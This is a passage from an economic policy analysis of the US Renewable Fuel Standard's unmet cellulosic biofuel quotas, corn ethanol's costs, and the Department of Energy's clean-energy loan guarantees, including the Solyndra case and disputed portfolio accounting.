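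The 2005 law required 250 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel in 2013. The 2007 law moved that requirement up to 2011 and raised it to 1 billion gallons in 2013 and 16 billion in 2022. No one was producing the fuel commercially when Congress passed the 2007 law.

Several groups had vouched for the plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2015) traces the claims of sufficient raw material to a 2005 study by the Departments of Energy and Agriculture, which looked for a billion tons of plant matter a year. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, whose members included companies developing the enzymes, said around the time of the final vote that biotechnology would make the quotas achievable. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had promoted cellulosic fuel in a 2004 report. President George W. Bush asked Congress in January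 2007 for 35 billion gallons of renewable and alternative fuels by 2017.

These claims differed in quality. The billion-ton study was serious work, but it estimated how much plant matter the country could grow and collect, not whether anyone could turn it into fuel at a price drivers would pay. On that question, Congress had mainly the word of people who hoped to sell the technology. Some observers already doubted the timetable, and within months the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, forecast that cellulosic output would miss it.

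The volumes had little analysis behind them. The Congressional Research Service quotes Breetz's finding that they had "no reference within the energy policy subsystem", meaning they did not come from the officials and specialists who normally work on energy. Given the evidence available in 2007, the cellulosic schedule was a distortion. A small quota that grew with output would have been easier to defend.

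### The law, the waiver and the fuel

The table compares the volumes in the law, the EPA's revised quotas and the RINs producers generated, in millions of ethanol-equivalent gallons. The quotas come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2025) and its 2015 briefing. The RIN figures come from the 2015 briefing for years before 2013, and from *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels*, published by the Department of Energy's Alternative Fuels Data Center, for 2013 onward.

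| Year | Volume in the 2007 law | EPA's revised quota | RINs generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.0, later rescinded | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45, struck down in court | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8, cut from 6.0 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | 140 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 191 |
| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | 252 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 315 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 413 |
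| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 506 |
| 2021 | 13,500 | 560 | 568 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 669 |
| 2023 | set by EPA | 840 | 774 |
| 2024 | set by EPA | 1,010, cut from 1,090 | 1,013 |
| 2025 | set by EPA | 1,210, cut from 1,380 | about 1,210 usable |
| 2026 | set by EPA | 1,360 | |

The 2012 quota of 10.45 million ethanol-equivalent gallons represented 8.65 million actual gallons, because some of the expected fuel contained more energy per gallon than ethanol. Producers made about 20,000 gallons of ethanol and a little diesel. The ethanol was exported to Brazil, so the EPA cancelled the compliance credits (RINs) attached to it, which left American refiners with almost nothing to buy.

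The close match in some later years is due in large part to the EPA setting quotas late. It issued its final quotas for 2014 and 2015 in November 2015, and those for 2020 and 2021 in July 2022, when most of the actual figures were already available.

The EPA's first forecasts depended heavily on what companies told it. In May 2009 the agency proposed to keep the 2010 quota at the full 100 million gallons, and expected 70 million of them from Cello Energy, an Alabama company that claimed to make diesel from wood and hay. Weeks later a jury found that Cello had defrauded an investor. The EPA cut the quota to 6.5 million gallons, which was still too high.

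Large factories eventually opened. In 2014 the Spanish company Abengoa started one in Kansas, and POET-DSM, a joint venture of an ethanol producer and a Dutch chemicals company, started another in Iowa. The chemicals company DuPont later opened a third, also in Iowa. POET-DSM's factory cost about $250 million and could in theory make 25 million gallons a year. That was about $10 per gallon of yearly capacity, compared with about $2 for a corn ethanol plant in 2006. Abengoa's American business went bankrupt in 2016, DuPont closed its factory in 2017, and POET-DSM stopped regular production in 2019.

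Cellulosic RINs jumped from 0.8 million in 2013 to 33 million in 2014 because the EPA agreed in July 2014 to count biogas as cellulosic fuel. Biogas, which is mostly methane, comes from rotting waste in landfills, sewage works and manure tanks. Companies clean it, compress or liquefy it, and sell it for trucks and buses that run on natural gas. Biogas supplied more than 97% of cellulosic RINs in 2014 and, according to the EIA's *New Renewable Fuel Standard volume targets facilitate renewable natural gas production* (2023), 99% in 2022.

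The EPA's cellulosic quota for 2026 is 1.36 billion RINs, about 8.5% of the 16 billion gallons that Congress set for 2022. Most of these RINs come from a fuel that Congress did not have in mind. The rest come from ethanol made from the fibre in corn kernels, which existing corn ethanol plants can produce alongside their usual output. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), the rule that sets the quotas for 2026 and 2027, assumes that 90% of these plants will do this and that about 1% of their output will count as cellulosic. With national output of around 16 billion gallons, that is over 100 million gallons, or about a tenth of the cellulosic quota. The EPA expects no other cellulosic fuel in either year, because no company has sustained production of any in the United States.

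The number of trucks able to burn biogas has limited its supply, whereas the EPA assumed in 2023 that production would be the limit. The agency has had to cut its own quotas for 2024 and 2025, even though the law requires it to choose volumes that will not need a waiver.

### A forecast coloured by a wish

The EPA's early quotas led to a court ruling on whether an official forecast may lean towards the result the agency wants. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, sued over the 2012 figure, which the EPA had set at 8.65 million gallons when the EIA had projected 6.9 million. Both agencies had assessed the same factories, but the EIA assumed that a new factory would run at a quarter of its capacity in its first year, while the EPA relied on the owners' expected start dates.

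The EPA said it was weighing uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry" because it feared that a low number would depress the market. The ethanol industry had been asking for this approach. When the EPA cut the 2011 quota, Bob Dinneen, president of the Renewable Fuels Association, urged it to keep cellulosic targets "ambitious" to attract investment, according to WATTAgNet's *Renewable fuel standard for ethanol in 2011 set at 13.95 billion gallons*.

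In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the quota. The judges allowed the EPA to differ from the EIA and to use the producers' own estimates with suitable caution, since hardly anyone else had the information. But they ruled that it could not deliberately accept a greater risk of guessing too high than of guessing too low. They said the EPA had let "the wish be father to the thought", whereas Congress had asked for a projection, which the judges took to mean a prediction of what would happen.

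The court also addressed the best argument for an optimistic target, that demanding rules can force industries to innovate. Courts had upheld such rules before, for example on diesel engines, but those rules put pressure on the companies that could solve the problem. Here the EPA put pressure on oil refiners instead. The judges summed up its message to cellulosic fuel producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The refiners could not ensure that the fuel was produced, and their competitors stood to profit if it was.

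The bias the court objected to accounted for only a small part of the error. The EIA, which had no stated aim of promoting the fuel, projected 5 million gallons for 2010, 3.9 million for 2011 and 6.9 million for 2012. Actual output was zero in the first two years and about 20,000 gallons in the third. The EIA's error for 2012 was four-fifths as large as the EPA's. Both agencies had started from the plans of companies that believed, or at least needed their investors to believe, that they were about to succeed.

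The ruling did not stop the EPA from overestimating output. Days after it, Endres and Endres (2013) wrote in *Successful Legal Challenge to Renewable Fuel Standard* that they expected it to have little long-term effect, because the EPA could still depart from the EIA's figures as long as it did not openly favour high estimates. The agency reset the 2012 quota to zero and later rescinded the 2011 quota. In August 2013 it set the 2013 quota at 6 million gallons, but actual output was about 0.8 million. The EPA lowered the quota to match actual output in May 2014, after the oil lobby and the refiners' association petitioned it.

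### What the error cost

For 2011 the direct cost is easy to work out. Refiners met part of their quota with credits left over from the previous year, which producers had earned under the looser definition in the 2005 law. For the rest they bought 4,248,388 waiver credits at $1.13 each:

4,248,388 × $1.13 = about $4.8 million

Americans used over 130 billion gallons of gasoline that year, so the charge came to less than four thousandths of a cent per gallon. The EPA also promised to refund the money if it rescinded the 2011 standard, as it later did.

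Refiners also had to replace the missing cellulosic fuel with other advanced fuels, mainly biodiesel and Brazilian sugarcane ethanol, because the EPA lowered the cellulosic quota but left the advanced quota above it unchanged at 1.35 billion gallons. In 2012 the gap was 490 million gallons. The appeals court allowed this because Congress had let the EPA choose whether to lower the advanced quota, and the other fuels were available. Investors and taxpayers also lost money. Federal grants and loan guarantees to eight cellulosic companies totaled about $928 million.

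Even so, the waiver served its purpose. Without it, the law would have required refiners to buy 250 million gallons of a fuel that was not available.

### Corn ethanol: land, food and emissions

Corn ethanol affected far more people, but it is hard to say how much of its growth the mandate caused. Ethanol production was already growing in 2005, helped by a tax credit of 51 cents a gallon, rising oil prices, and refiners' need to replace MTBE, an additive that had polluted groundwater. In 2007 American plants made about 6.5 billion gallons, while the law required only 4.7 billion. Studies that attribute most of the later growth to the mandate, rather than to the market, find that the mandate had larger effects.

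On emissions, the argument is mainly about land. Growing corn and distilling it releases greenhouse gases, but the crop also takes carbon dioxide out of the air, and on that count ethanol usually comes out ahead of gasoline. *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land-Use Change* (Searchinger et al., 2008) also counted the carbon released when farmers elsewhere clear forest and grassland to replace the diverted grain. It used a model of world agriculture to estimate how much land they would clear, and spread the carbon released over 30 years of ethanol production. Without land clearing, it put ethanol's emissions at 74 grams per megajoule of energy, against 92 for gasoline, a saving of 20%. Land clearing added 104 grams, which made ethanol's emissions nearly twice those of gasoline.

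Later researchers accepted the principle but disputed the number. Hertel and colleagues (2010) accounted for higher crop yields and lower consumption when prices rise, and estimated 27 grams, about a quarter of the first estimate but still enough to cancel ethanol's advantage on the older figures. Scully and colleagues (2021) reviewed more recent work and put the land effect at about 4 grams. With more efficient distilleries, that made ethanol's emissions 46% lower than gasoline's. The EPA's 2010 analysis had put the saving at 21%, just above the 20% that Congress required of new corn ethanol plants.

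*Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark et al., 2022) modelled the effects of the 2007 expansion by comparing what American farmers did between 2008 and 2016 with an estimate of what they would have done under the smaller 2005 law. It estimated that the expansion raised corn prices by 30%, added 2.1 million hectares of cropland (an increase of 2.4%), raised fertiliser use by 3% to 8%, and increased fertiliser runoff into rivers. Counting only land converted inside the United States, it estimated that corn ethanol was no less carbon-intensive than gasoline and probably at least 24% more so.

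Critics led by Farzad Taheripour, an economist at Purdue University, including scientists from Argonne National Laboratory, replied that the study had exaggerated the effect on prices, counted temporarily idle cropland as newly converted, and assumed too much carbon loss from the soil. Lark's team rejected the criticisms. The EPA's 2025 report to Congress attributed a smaller share of the growth in ethanol and cropland to the mandate, with a range that started at zero.

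Officials have not settled whether corn ethanol benefits the climate either. In 2023 the EPA compared five models and found that their estimates of land-use change varied significantly. In June 2025 the D.C. Circuit left the 2023 to 2025 quotas in force but sent them back to the EPA, partly because the agency had disregarded its own review of the climate research without adequate explanation. The climate benefit of corn ethanol seems uncertain and could be negative, which is a weak basis for a quota of 15 billion gallons.

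The evidence on food prices is firmer. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2009 that ethanol accounted for 10% to 15% of the rise in American food prices between April 2007 and April 2008, or less than one percentage point. Corn is a small part of the price of an American meal, but people in poor countries who buy grain and cook it feel far more of the change. Roberts and Schlenker (2013) estimated that the mandate raised world prices of the main staple crops by about 30%, or 20% after allowing for the third of the corn that comes back from distilleries as animal feed. Defenders of the mandate note that corn prices fell by about half between 2012 and 2014 while ethanol production stayed high. The fall shows that the 2012 drought had also raised prices, but it does not show what they would have been without ethanol.

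The cellulosic error cost refiners little compared with what the mandate may have cost corn buyers. American farmers harvested about 13 billion bushels of corn a year between 2008 and 2016, at an average price of about $4.50. If the mandate raised the price by 30%, it added about $1 a bushel, and buyers paid corn growers about $13 billion a year more than they otherwise would have. Even a tenth of that would be more than 250 times what refiners paid for waiver credits in 2011.

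### Who gained, and how they voted

The best-known evidence on the politics comes from *Some Inconvenient Truths About Climate Change Policy* (2015), in which the economists Stephen Holland, Jonathan Hughes, Christopher Knittel and Nathan Parker simulated several ways to cut transport emissions and worked out who would gain and lose in each American county. The alternatives to a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits emissions and companies trade permits, included a renewable fuel mandate and cost 2.5 to 4 times as much for the same cut. The mandate followed the pattern that Stigler described, with a small loss for people in most counties and gains of more than $6,000 a year per person in a few farming counties.

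The economists then looked at the 2009 House vote on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have set up a cap-and-trade system and weakened the fuel mandate. The bill passed 219 to 212. Among members whose districts would fare equally well under cap-and-trade, those whose districts gained more from the fuel mandate were less likely to vote for the bill. Campaign contributions followed the same pattern.

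This is good evidence that the mandate gave legislators something to protect, but weaker evidence about why the mandate exists. The gains came from a simulation, the vote was on a different bill, and voters in farm districts may have disliked cap-and-trade for other reasons, such as the price of fertiliser. The 2007 law passed by margins far too large for farm states to have carried it alone. It had the kind of coalition Yandle described, in which people worried about oil imports, the war in Iraq and the climate supported the law while corn growers collected most of the money.

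The law's emissions rule favoured established producers. Corn ethanol from a plant built after December 2007 must emit at least 20% less than gasoline, but Congress exempted older plants, including distilleries that ran on coal.

The farm lobby's power has limits. Ted Cruz won the Iowa caucus in 2016 after the state's governor urged voters to reject him over his opposition to the mandate. But in the Senate, where Iowa has as many votes as California, the mandate's supporters are hard to beat. In April 2015, 37 senators from both parties signed a letter calling for a strong standard. Members of Congress introduced bills to repeal or shrink the mandate in one Congress after another, and all those the Congressional Research Service listed for 2011 to 2015 failed.

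### The case for the mandate

Defenders of the mandate argue first that Congress never gave the cellulosic industry the steady market it was promised. Investors learned from each waiver that the quota would shrink whenever the industry struggled, and the EPA often issued quotas a year or more late. Waiver credits also capped what a refiner would pay for cellulosic fuel. POET, one of the few companies that built a factory, warned in 2015 that it would stop investing in American cellulosic plants unless the EPA proposed higher quotas. The 2008 financial crisis made lenders warier of a process that nobody had proved at full scale.

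This is partly right, since a higher quota might have led a few factories to open sooner. But the argument cannot explain the early years, when the quota exceeded output and any company that made a gallon had a buyer. The factories that did open had trouble with the process itself, for instance with grit and soil in bales of corn stalks.

The mandate is easier to defend for corn ethanol and biogas. Ethanol makes up about a tenth of American gasoline and raises its octane, so refiners would want a good deal of it anyway. Distilleries have also become more efficient, and Argonne's scientists estimated that the emissions from making a gallon of ethanol fell by 23% between 2005 and 2019. Collecting methane from landfills and manure can help the climate, since methane warms it much faster than carbon dioxide does. The mandate has also supported farm incomes, which was always one of its purposes.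 People who value that may reasonably accept the cost, although a direct payment to farmers would be cheaper for drivers and easier to see.

### The record quotas of 2026

The mandate also stayed in place after a second forecast proved wrong. In 2007 most forecasters expected Americans to use more gasoline every year, but Americans used less, and most cars and filling stations could handle only a 10% blend of ethanol. Ten per cent of about 135 billion gallons of gasoline is 13.5 billion, which is below the 15 billion that the law left for corn. The EPA tried to use its general waiver to lower the total quota for this reason, but in 2017 the D.C. Circuit ruled that "inadequate supply" meant a shortage of renewable fuel, not a shortage of ways for drivers to use it. The EPA later ordered refiners to make up 500 million gallons, half in 2022 and half in 2023. It could easily lower the cellulosic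 quota because that waiver had a clear trigger, while the general waiver covered only the problems its drafters had foreseen.

The mandate continued after the schedule in the law ran out in 2022, because Congress had set no expiry date. The EPA now had more discretion, and the reasons for the programme had changed with the politics. The EPA finished the rule for 2026 and 2027 in March 2026 and published it on 1 April, about 17 months after the legal deadline for 2026. The rule requires 25.82 billion RINs in 2026 and 25.98 billion in 2027, excluding the extra volumes described below. Bloomberg Law's *US Refiners Sue Over Trump’s Record-High Biofuel Quotas* (2026) reports that the quota for biomass-based diesel rose by more than 60% in a bid to lift weak crop prices. EPA's *Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim as "putting American farmers first" and predicts more than $10 billion for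 rural economies, over 100,000 jobs and a cut of about 300,000 barrels a day in dependence on foreign oil.

The agency still leaves room for 15 billion gallons of conventional fuel but expects supply to fall short, and it relies on extra diesel made from soybean oil and other fats to fill the gap. This time the fuel exists and the factories to make it have already been built, and the dispute is about cost and who should pay.

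Refiners sued at the end of May. Their trade association, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), calls the rule the most expensive regulation of President Trump's second term. Biofuels Digest's *AFPM sues EPA over RFS 2026-2027 RVO* (2026) reports AFPM's estimate of more than $106 billion over two years, or 26 to 35 cents per gallon of gasoline and diesel, and adds that the EPA's own analysis shows a cost of more than $20 billion a year. AFPM's estimate, about $53 billion a year, works out at almost $2 for every RIN refiners must hand in, which suggests that it includes the full market price of every credit and probably explains why it is so much higher than the EPA's. Much of that money goes from refiners to biofuel producers and blenders, some of whom pass it on as cheaper fuel, so it is a transfer as well as a cost. The $20 billion is closer to what the country as a whole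 would lose, a large sum for a programme whose climate benefit is in doubt.

Other groups challenged the rule for different reasons. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, sued because more cropland could harm endangered species, and Argus Media's *Biofuel groups come to EPA's defense in RFS lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court joined the center's case to the others. The biogas producers' association sued over the cut to the 2025 cellulosic quota, as Krueger (2026) reported in *AFPM files legal challenge against RFS 'Set 2' rule*. The biogas industry had barely figured in the 2007 debate but now had its own quota to defend. Ethanol and biodiesel groups joined the case on the EPA's side.

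Exemptions for small refineries are also disputed. A small refinery can request one if the mandate causes it disproportionate hardship, and in August 2025 the EPA ruled on 175 requests, many of them years old. Each exemption shrinks the market for biofuel unless others make up the volume, so the agency added 70% of the volume it had excused for 2023 to 2025 to the quotas for 2026 and 2027. This brought the totals to 26.81 billion RINs for 2026 and 27.02 billion for 2027. The EPA has since excused 29 small refiners from nearly 1.8 billion gallons for 2025, according to Law360's *EPA Grants 29 Small Refiners Renewable Fuel Exemptions*. In September 2026 the Renewable Fuels Association went to court over two rounds of exemptions the EPA had granted in August, AgWired's *RFA Files Challenge to Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) reported. The House passed a bill in May 2026 to phase out most of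 these exemptions after 2027 and allow year-round sales of gasoline with 15% ethanol.

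## Clean-energy loan guarantees, 2005 to 2026

The Energy Policy Act of 2005, which set the first biofuel quotas, also let the Department of Energy guarantee loans for new energy technology. A guarantee looks free when it is signed because taxpayers pay only if the borrower fails, whereas drivers pay for a quota each time they buy fuel. The department already had reason to know the risk, since the sponsors of the Great Plains coal plant had defaulted on a $1.5 billion guaranteed loan in 1985. The best-known borrower under the new programme, the solar panel maker Solyndra, went bankrupt in 2011 and cost taxpayers more than $500 million. Whether that failure discredits the other loans depends partly on the accounting, and official figures for the whole portfolio have ranged from a net cost of $2.2 billion to a net gain of $5.87 billion.

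### How a guarantee works

The programme is called Title XVII, after the part of the act that created it. Under section 1703, a project must prevent, reduce or store emissions, using technology that is new or significantly better than what American companies already use commercially. Banks know little about the first plant of its kind, so they charge a lot to finance it or refuse. If the government promises to repay the loan when the borrower cannot, the bank no longer needs to worry about whether the plant will work.

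A loan guarantee gives the bank little reason to check whether the borrower can repay, and the law includes safeguards meant to make up for that. Under the U.S. Code, a guarantee can cover at most 80% of a project's cost, so the owners must risk some money of their own. The borrower must repay within 30 years or 90% of the plant's useful life, whichever is shorter. Before signing, the energy secretary must consult the Treasury and find a "reasonable prospect of repayment."

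GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015) describes two forms of guarantee. In a partial guarantee, a private bank makes the loan and DOE covers up to 80% of it, so the bank can lose the rest. In a full guarantee, DOE covers the whole loan and the lender is the Federal Financing Bank, which the Treasury supervises, so the government is in effect lending the money itself.

Either Congress or the borrower also has to pay for the risk in advance. Congress at first provided no money for this, so young companies with no sales faced a heavy charge. The department invited applications in 2006 but had issued no guarantees when President Barack Obama took office in January 2009.

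Obama's economic stimulus, passed in February 2009, added section 1705 to the loan guarantee programme. Congress provided nearly $6 billion to pay the risk charge for borrowers and later cut this to $2.5 billion, enough for about $18 billion of guarantees. Section 1705 covered ordinary commercial technology, such as wind farms, and expired on 30 September 2011. The programme, created for untried technology, had become partly a way to start construction quickly in a recession. The same office runs a vehicle programme, created by the 2007 law that set the cellulosic biofuel quotas. It lends directly to makers of fuel-efficient cars and parts, and its original limit was $25 billion.

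The risk charge is the credit subsidy cost, meaning the expected net cost to the government over the whole life of the loan. Officials estimate what the government will pay out and get back, convert both to today's money, and subtract. Suppose the government lends $100 million for one year at 5%, and the Treasury can borrow at 3%. If repayment were certain, the government would receive $105 million, worth 105 ÷ 1.03 = $101.9 million today, and the loan would make a gain of $1.9 million. Now suppose that the borrower has a 10% chance of failing, in which case the government recovers 40% of what it is owed:

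- expected receipts: (0.9 × $105 million) + (0.1 × $42 million) = $98.7 million
- value today: $98.7 million ÷ 1.03 = $95.8 million
- credit subsidy cost: $100 million − $95.8 million = $4.2 million

Real loans last for decades, so the department gives each borrower a credit rating and looks up how often companies with that rating have defaulted. In GAO's example, the chance of default in year 10 of a 25-year loan is 11% for a borrower rated BB+ and 60% for one rated CCC. The department re-estimates the cost every year. If it has risen, the Treasury covers the increase without another vote in Congress.

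### Solyndra's sales contracts

Solyndra made solar panels from glass tubes coated with a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium instead of the usual silicon. It applied for a guarantee while George W. Bush was president. In January 2009 the department's credit committee sent the application back for more work, and in March, under the new administration, the department provisionally approved it. In September 2009 the department signed the programme's first guarantee, $535 million for Solyndra's second factory in Fremont, California. The Federal Financing Bank paid out about $528 million before September 2011, when Solyndra filed for bankruptcy and began laying off 1,100 people.

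The fullest official account of the deception is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015). Over four years, investigators compared what Solyndra had told officials with the company's own emails and records. *Investigation finds Solyndra leaders repeatedly misled federal officials*, a Washington Post story published by SBS, gives many of the details.

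In late 2008 Solyndra told the department that four customers would buy $1.4 billion of panels over five years. One of them had already negotiated a large discount. A second customer told investigators that a Solyndra executive had wanted his contract to show larger volumes and had assured him he would not have to buy them. By May 2009, when an engineering firm hired by the department judged the company sound, all four customers had discounts. Solyndra then told the credit rating agency Fitch that it had seven contracts worth $1.9 billion and had cut no prices. It had cut prices for all seven, and its largest contract customer had said it would buy no more panels that year because they cost too much.

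Officials could have discovered much of this themselves. Solyndra gave the department a spreadsheet of its true sales for the first half of 2009. It showed customers buying fewer panels at lower prices, but the loan officers told investigators that they had not examined it closely. The company also gave the department a contract amendment that released one customer from buying $300 million of panels. A consultant later told the department that the customer still had to buy them, according to POWER's *OIG*, a trade-magazine article.

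About a week before the signing, an employee in the loan office noticed that another part of the department expected rooftop solar systems to cost $2.50 a watt in 2015. The projection for Solyndra's product was $3.19, or 28% more. The employee emailed superiors about it three times, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *DOE Failed to Catch Solyndra's Misrepresentations*, but they went ahead. Solyndra later blamed its failure on the collapse in solar prices, which was faster than most people expected. But its panels were already too expensive before the collapse, and its customers had told it so.

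The inspector general called the conduct of certain Solyndra officials "at best, reckless and irresponsible" and, at worst, an organised deception. He also found the Energy Department's checks "less than fully effective". The Justice Department decided not to prosecute. Defence lawyers had argued that prosecutors would struggle to present the government as a victim because its officials had rushed to approve the loan in time for a political event and had missed evidence available to them.

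### Pressure and politics

Loan staff told the investigators that they had felt "tremendous pressure, in general, to process loan guarantee applications", which they attributed to interest from the department's leaders, the administration, Congress and the applicants. Pressure to work fast is different from an order to approve Solyndra. The investigators did not examine whether political favouritism had influenced the decision, so their report neither supports nor refutes that accusation. William Yeatman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the omission and thought the report shifted too much blame onto the company.

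The Treasury provides better evidence of haste. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Consultation on Solyndra Loan Guarantee Was Rushed* (2012) found that Treasury officials heard in March 2009 that a press release was coming, and completed their review in about a day. They asked why the loan would cover 73% of the project's cost instead of 65%, and why the government was guaranteeing the whole loan. One internal email read, "the train really has left the station on this deal". The officials later told auditors that they had had enough time.

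A $535 million loan covering 73% of project costs implies a total cost of about $733 million. At the suggested 65%, the loan would have been about $476 million. With the suggested 80% guarantee, the government would have risked about $381 million of that and a private bank about $95 million, giving the bank a strong reason to check the project's finances.

Republicans went further in *The Solyndra Failure* (2012), a report by the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, published three months before a presidential election. They found that the administration had scheduled an event to announce the signing, with Vice President Joe Biden appearing by satellite, before the White House budget office began its analysis. They also found that George Kaiser, a billionaire who had raised money for Obama and whose family foundation was behind Solyndra's largest investor, was closely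 involved in the company's main decisions about the loan. They did not claim in their twelve findings that the White House chose Solyndra to reward him.

The committee objected most firmly to a deal made in February 2011, when Solyndra was running out of cash. The department agreed that investors who put in new money could recover it ahead of the government if the company failed. Title XVII required that a guaranteed loan "is not subordinate to other financing". The department's lawyers argued that this applied only at signing, but the committee's staff called the deal a plain breach of the law. In December 2020, Congress rewrote the clause to ban such arrangements at any time, including in a rescue. It also required the Treasury to write an analysis of every proposed guarantee. Since 2021, the energy secretary has had to certify that political influence did not affect the choice of project.

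The Solyndra guarantee was a distortion, because the department already had evidence contradicting the sales forecasts it relied on. Solyndra's false claims and the hurry to announce a success both contributed, and neither would have been enough alone.

### The rest of the portfolio

By November 2014 the office had 34 loans and guarantees for 30 projects, and five borrowers had defaulted. Besides Solyndra, these were Abound Solar, a Colorado panel maker; Beacon Power, which stored electricity in spinning flywheels; Fisker, which made expensive plug-in hybrid cars; and Vehicle Production Group, which made vans for wheelchair users. Beacon had a $43 million guarantee, and its debt was back in repayment after a restructuring. Another company bought the department's $50 million loan to Vehicle Production Group for $3 million. In all, the department had promised the five borrowers $1.53 billion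 but paid out less than 60% of it, because it releases money in stages as borrowers meet conditions.

GAO's figures show how the expected cost of each type of loan changed, in millions of dollars. A minus sign means an expected gain.

| Type of project | Paid out by November 2014 | Expected cost when signed | Expected cost in November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power plants | 9,641 | 1,233 | 1,163 |
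| Wind farms | 1,580 | 48 | 31 |
| Solar panel factories | 596 | 58 | 591 |
| Geothermal plants | 473 | 34 | 50 |
| Other projects under section 1705 | 409 | 25 | 40 |
| Nuclear reactors | 1,725 | −73 | −68 |
| Car factories | 7,281 | 3,163 | 404 |
| Total | 21,706 | 4,488 | 2,211 |

The panel factories cost the department ten times what it had expected, and it lost almost everything it had paid out to them. The solar power plants received sixteen times as much money and stayed within the estimate. The main difference was who bore the risk of selling the product. The factories had to sell their panels at the market price, while most of the power plants had contracts to sell their electricity to a utility for 20 or 25 years. All 21 projects with such a contract or something similar were still paying back their loans in 2014, and none of the five borrowers that failed had such a contract. Many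 of the utilities had signed because state laws required them to buy renewable power, so their customers bore much of the risk that it would turn out to be expensive.

A contract protects a lender only if the plant works. Ivanpah, a Californian plant that uses mirrors to boil water at the top of towers, has produced less electricity than its backers expected, as Scientific American's *Obama Has Done More for Clean Energy Than You Think* notes. Crescent Dunes in Nevada, which stored heat in molten salt, broke down repeatedly and lost its only customer in 2019. The plant had a $737 million guarantee, and the government recovered about $200 million of the $425 million still owed. Plants with ordinary solar panels did better. The first few US plants of this kind larger than 100 megawatts had federal guarantees, and private lenders have since financed many more without them.

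Defenders usually cite Tesla among the programme's successes. It borrowed $465 million in 2010 and repaid it in 2013, nine years early. The department had negotiated an option to buy Tesla shares, but the early repayment cancelled it. A lender earns only interest, however rich the borrower becomes, but can lose nearly all the money it lent if the borrower fails.

The expected cost of the vehicle loans fell by $2.76 billion, mostly because one borrower's credit rating improved. GAO does not name the borrower, but the sum is so large that it was almost certainly Ford, which had borrowed $5.9 billion during the car industry's crisis in 2009. The reduction was more than three times the estimated cost of all five defaults, and it came mostly from an established carmaker's recovery rather than from the choice of a promising new technology.

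### A gain of $5.87 billion or a cost of $2.2 billion

The Trump administration renamed the loan office the Office of Energy Dominance Financing. The Department of Energy's *DOE EDF*, a presentation for possible borrowers, gives its record up to 30 June 2026. The office had paid out $52.8 billion and collected $6.9 billion in interest. It put actual and estimated losses at $1.03 billion, or 2.0% of the money paid out, and its net effect on the federal budget at plus $5.87 billion. The calculation is a single subtraction:

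$6.9 billion − $1.03 billion = $5.87 billion

According to a footnote, the Treasury's own cost of borrowing has not been subtracted from the interest figure. This is like a bank reporting its profits without subtracting the interest it pays to depositors.

That cost could easily turn the gain into a loss. If the borrowers paid 4% on average and the Treasury paid 3.5%, seven-eighths of the interest, about $6.04 billion, would have gone to the Treasury's creditors. The remaining $860 million would fall $170 million short of covering the losses. If the Treasury had paid 3%, the office would have a net gain of about $700 million. The real margin is probably thin, because the law sets the rate on vehicle loans equal to the Treasury's rate, so the $1 billion or more in interest on those loans is not a gain.

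In 2014 the Department of Energy expected to collect $5 billion in interest over the life of its loans, and several newspapers mistakenly reported that as a $5 billion profit. Fortune (2013) published a column by a writer who disliked government lending in general but thought taxpayers might make money on these loans.

GAO's estimate of $2.21 billion is a credit subsidy cost, so it accounts for the Treasury's borrowing costs. Of that, $807 million came from the five defaults, and the other $1.40 billion was the expected net cost of the 29 remaining loans. Administration cost another $312 million up to 2014, and borrowers' fees covered $196 million of it.

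The forecast for those 29 loans looks too pessimistic so far, though some of the old loans still have years to run. Losses on the whole portfolio had reached $1.03 billion by 2026. That figure is not quite comparable with the $807 million, but later defaults probably added a few hundred million dollars at most.

However, the 2% loss rate makes the program look better than it should. About $31 billion of the $52.8 billion was paid out after November 2014, and the defaults described above all come from loans made between 2009 and 2011. New loans increase the total paid out immediately, but any losses on them appear years later. The $1.03 billion in losses is 4.7% of the $21.7 billion paid out by November 2014.

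Some of the newer money looks safe, much of it lent to two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which are now running and whose owners can recover costs from electricity customers. But the vehicle programme had paid out $20 billion by September 2025, nearly $13 billion more than in 2014, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Most of that went to factories for electric cars and batteries, which, like Solyndra, have to find their own buyers, though several have large carmakers behind them. Another $73.5 billion of signed loans had not been paid out by June 2026, and some of it never will be. In January the Department of Energy announced that it was restructuring, revising or eliminating more than $83 billion of loans and provisional commitments from the Biden years.

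### Private investors lost more

Private investors were as enthusiastic about clean energy as the government, and they lost a larger share of their money. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies, expecting most to fail and the gains from one or two to cover the losses. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) estimates that these firms put $25 billion into clean-energy companies between 2006 and 2011 and lost more than half of it. Annual investment rose from $1.75 billion in 2006 to over $5 billion in 2008, then fell to $2 billion by 2013. At the height of the boom, John Doerr, a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, said green technology was "bigger than the Internet", and Goldman Sachs forecast oil at $200 a barrel.

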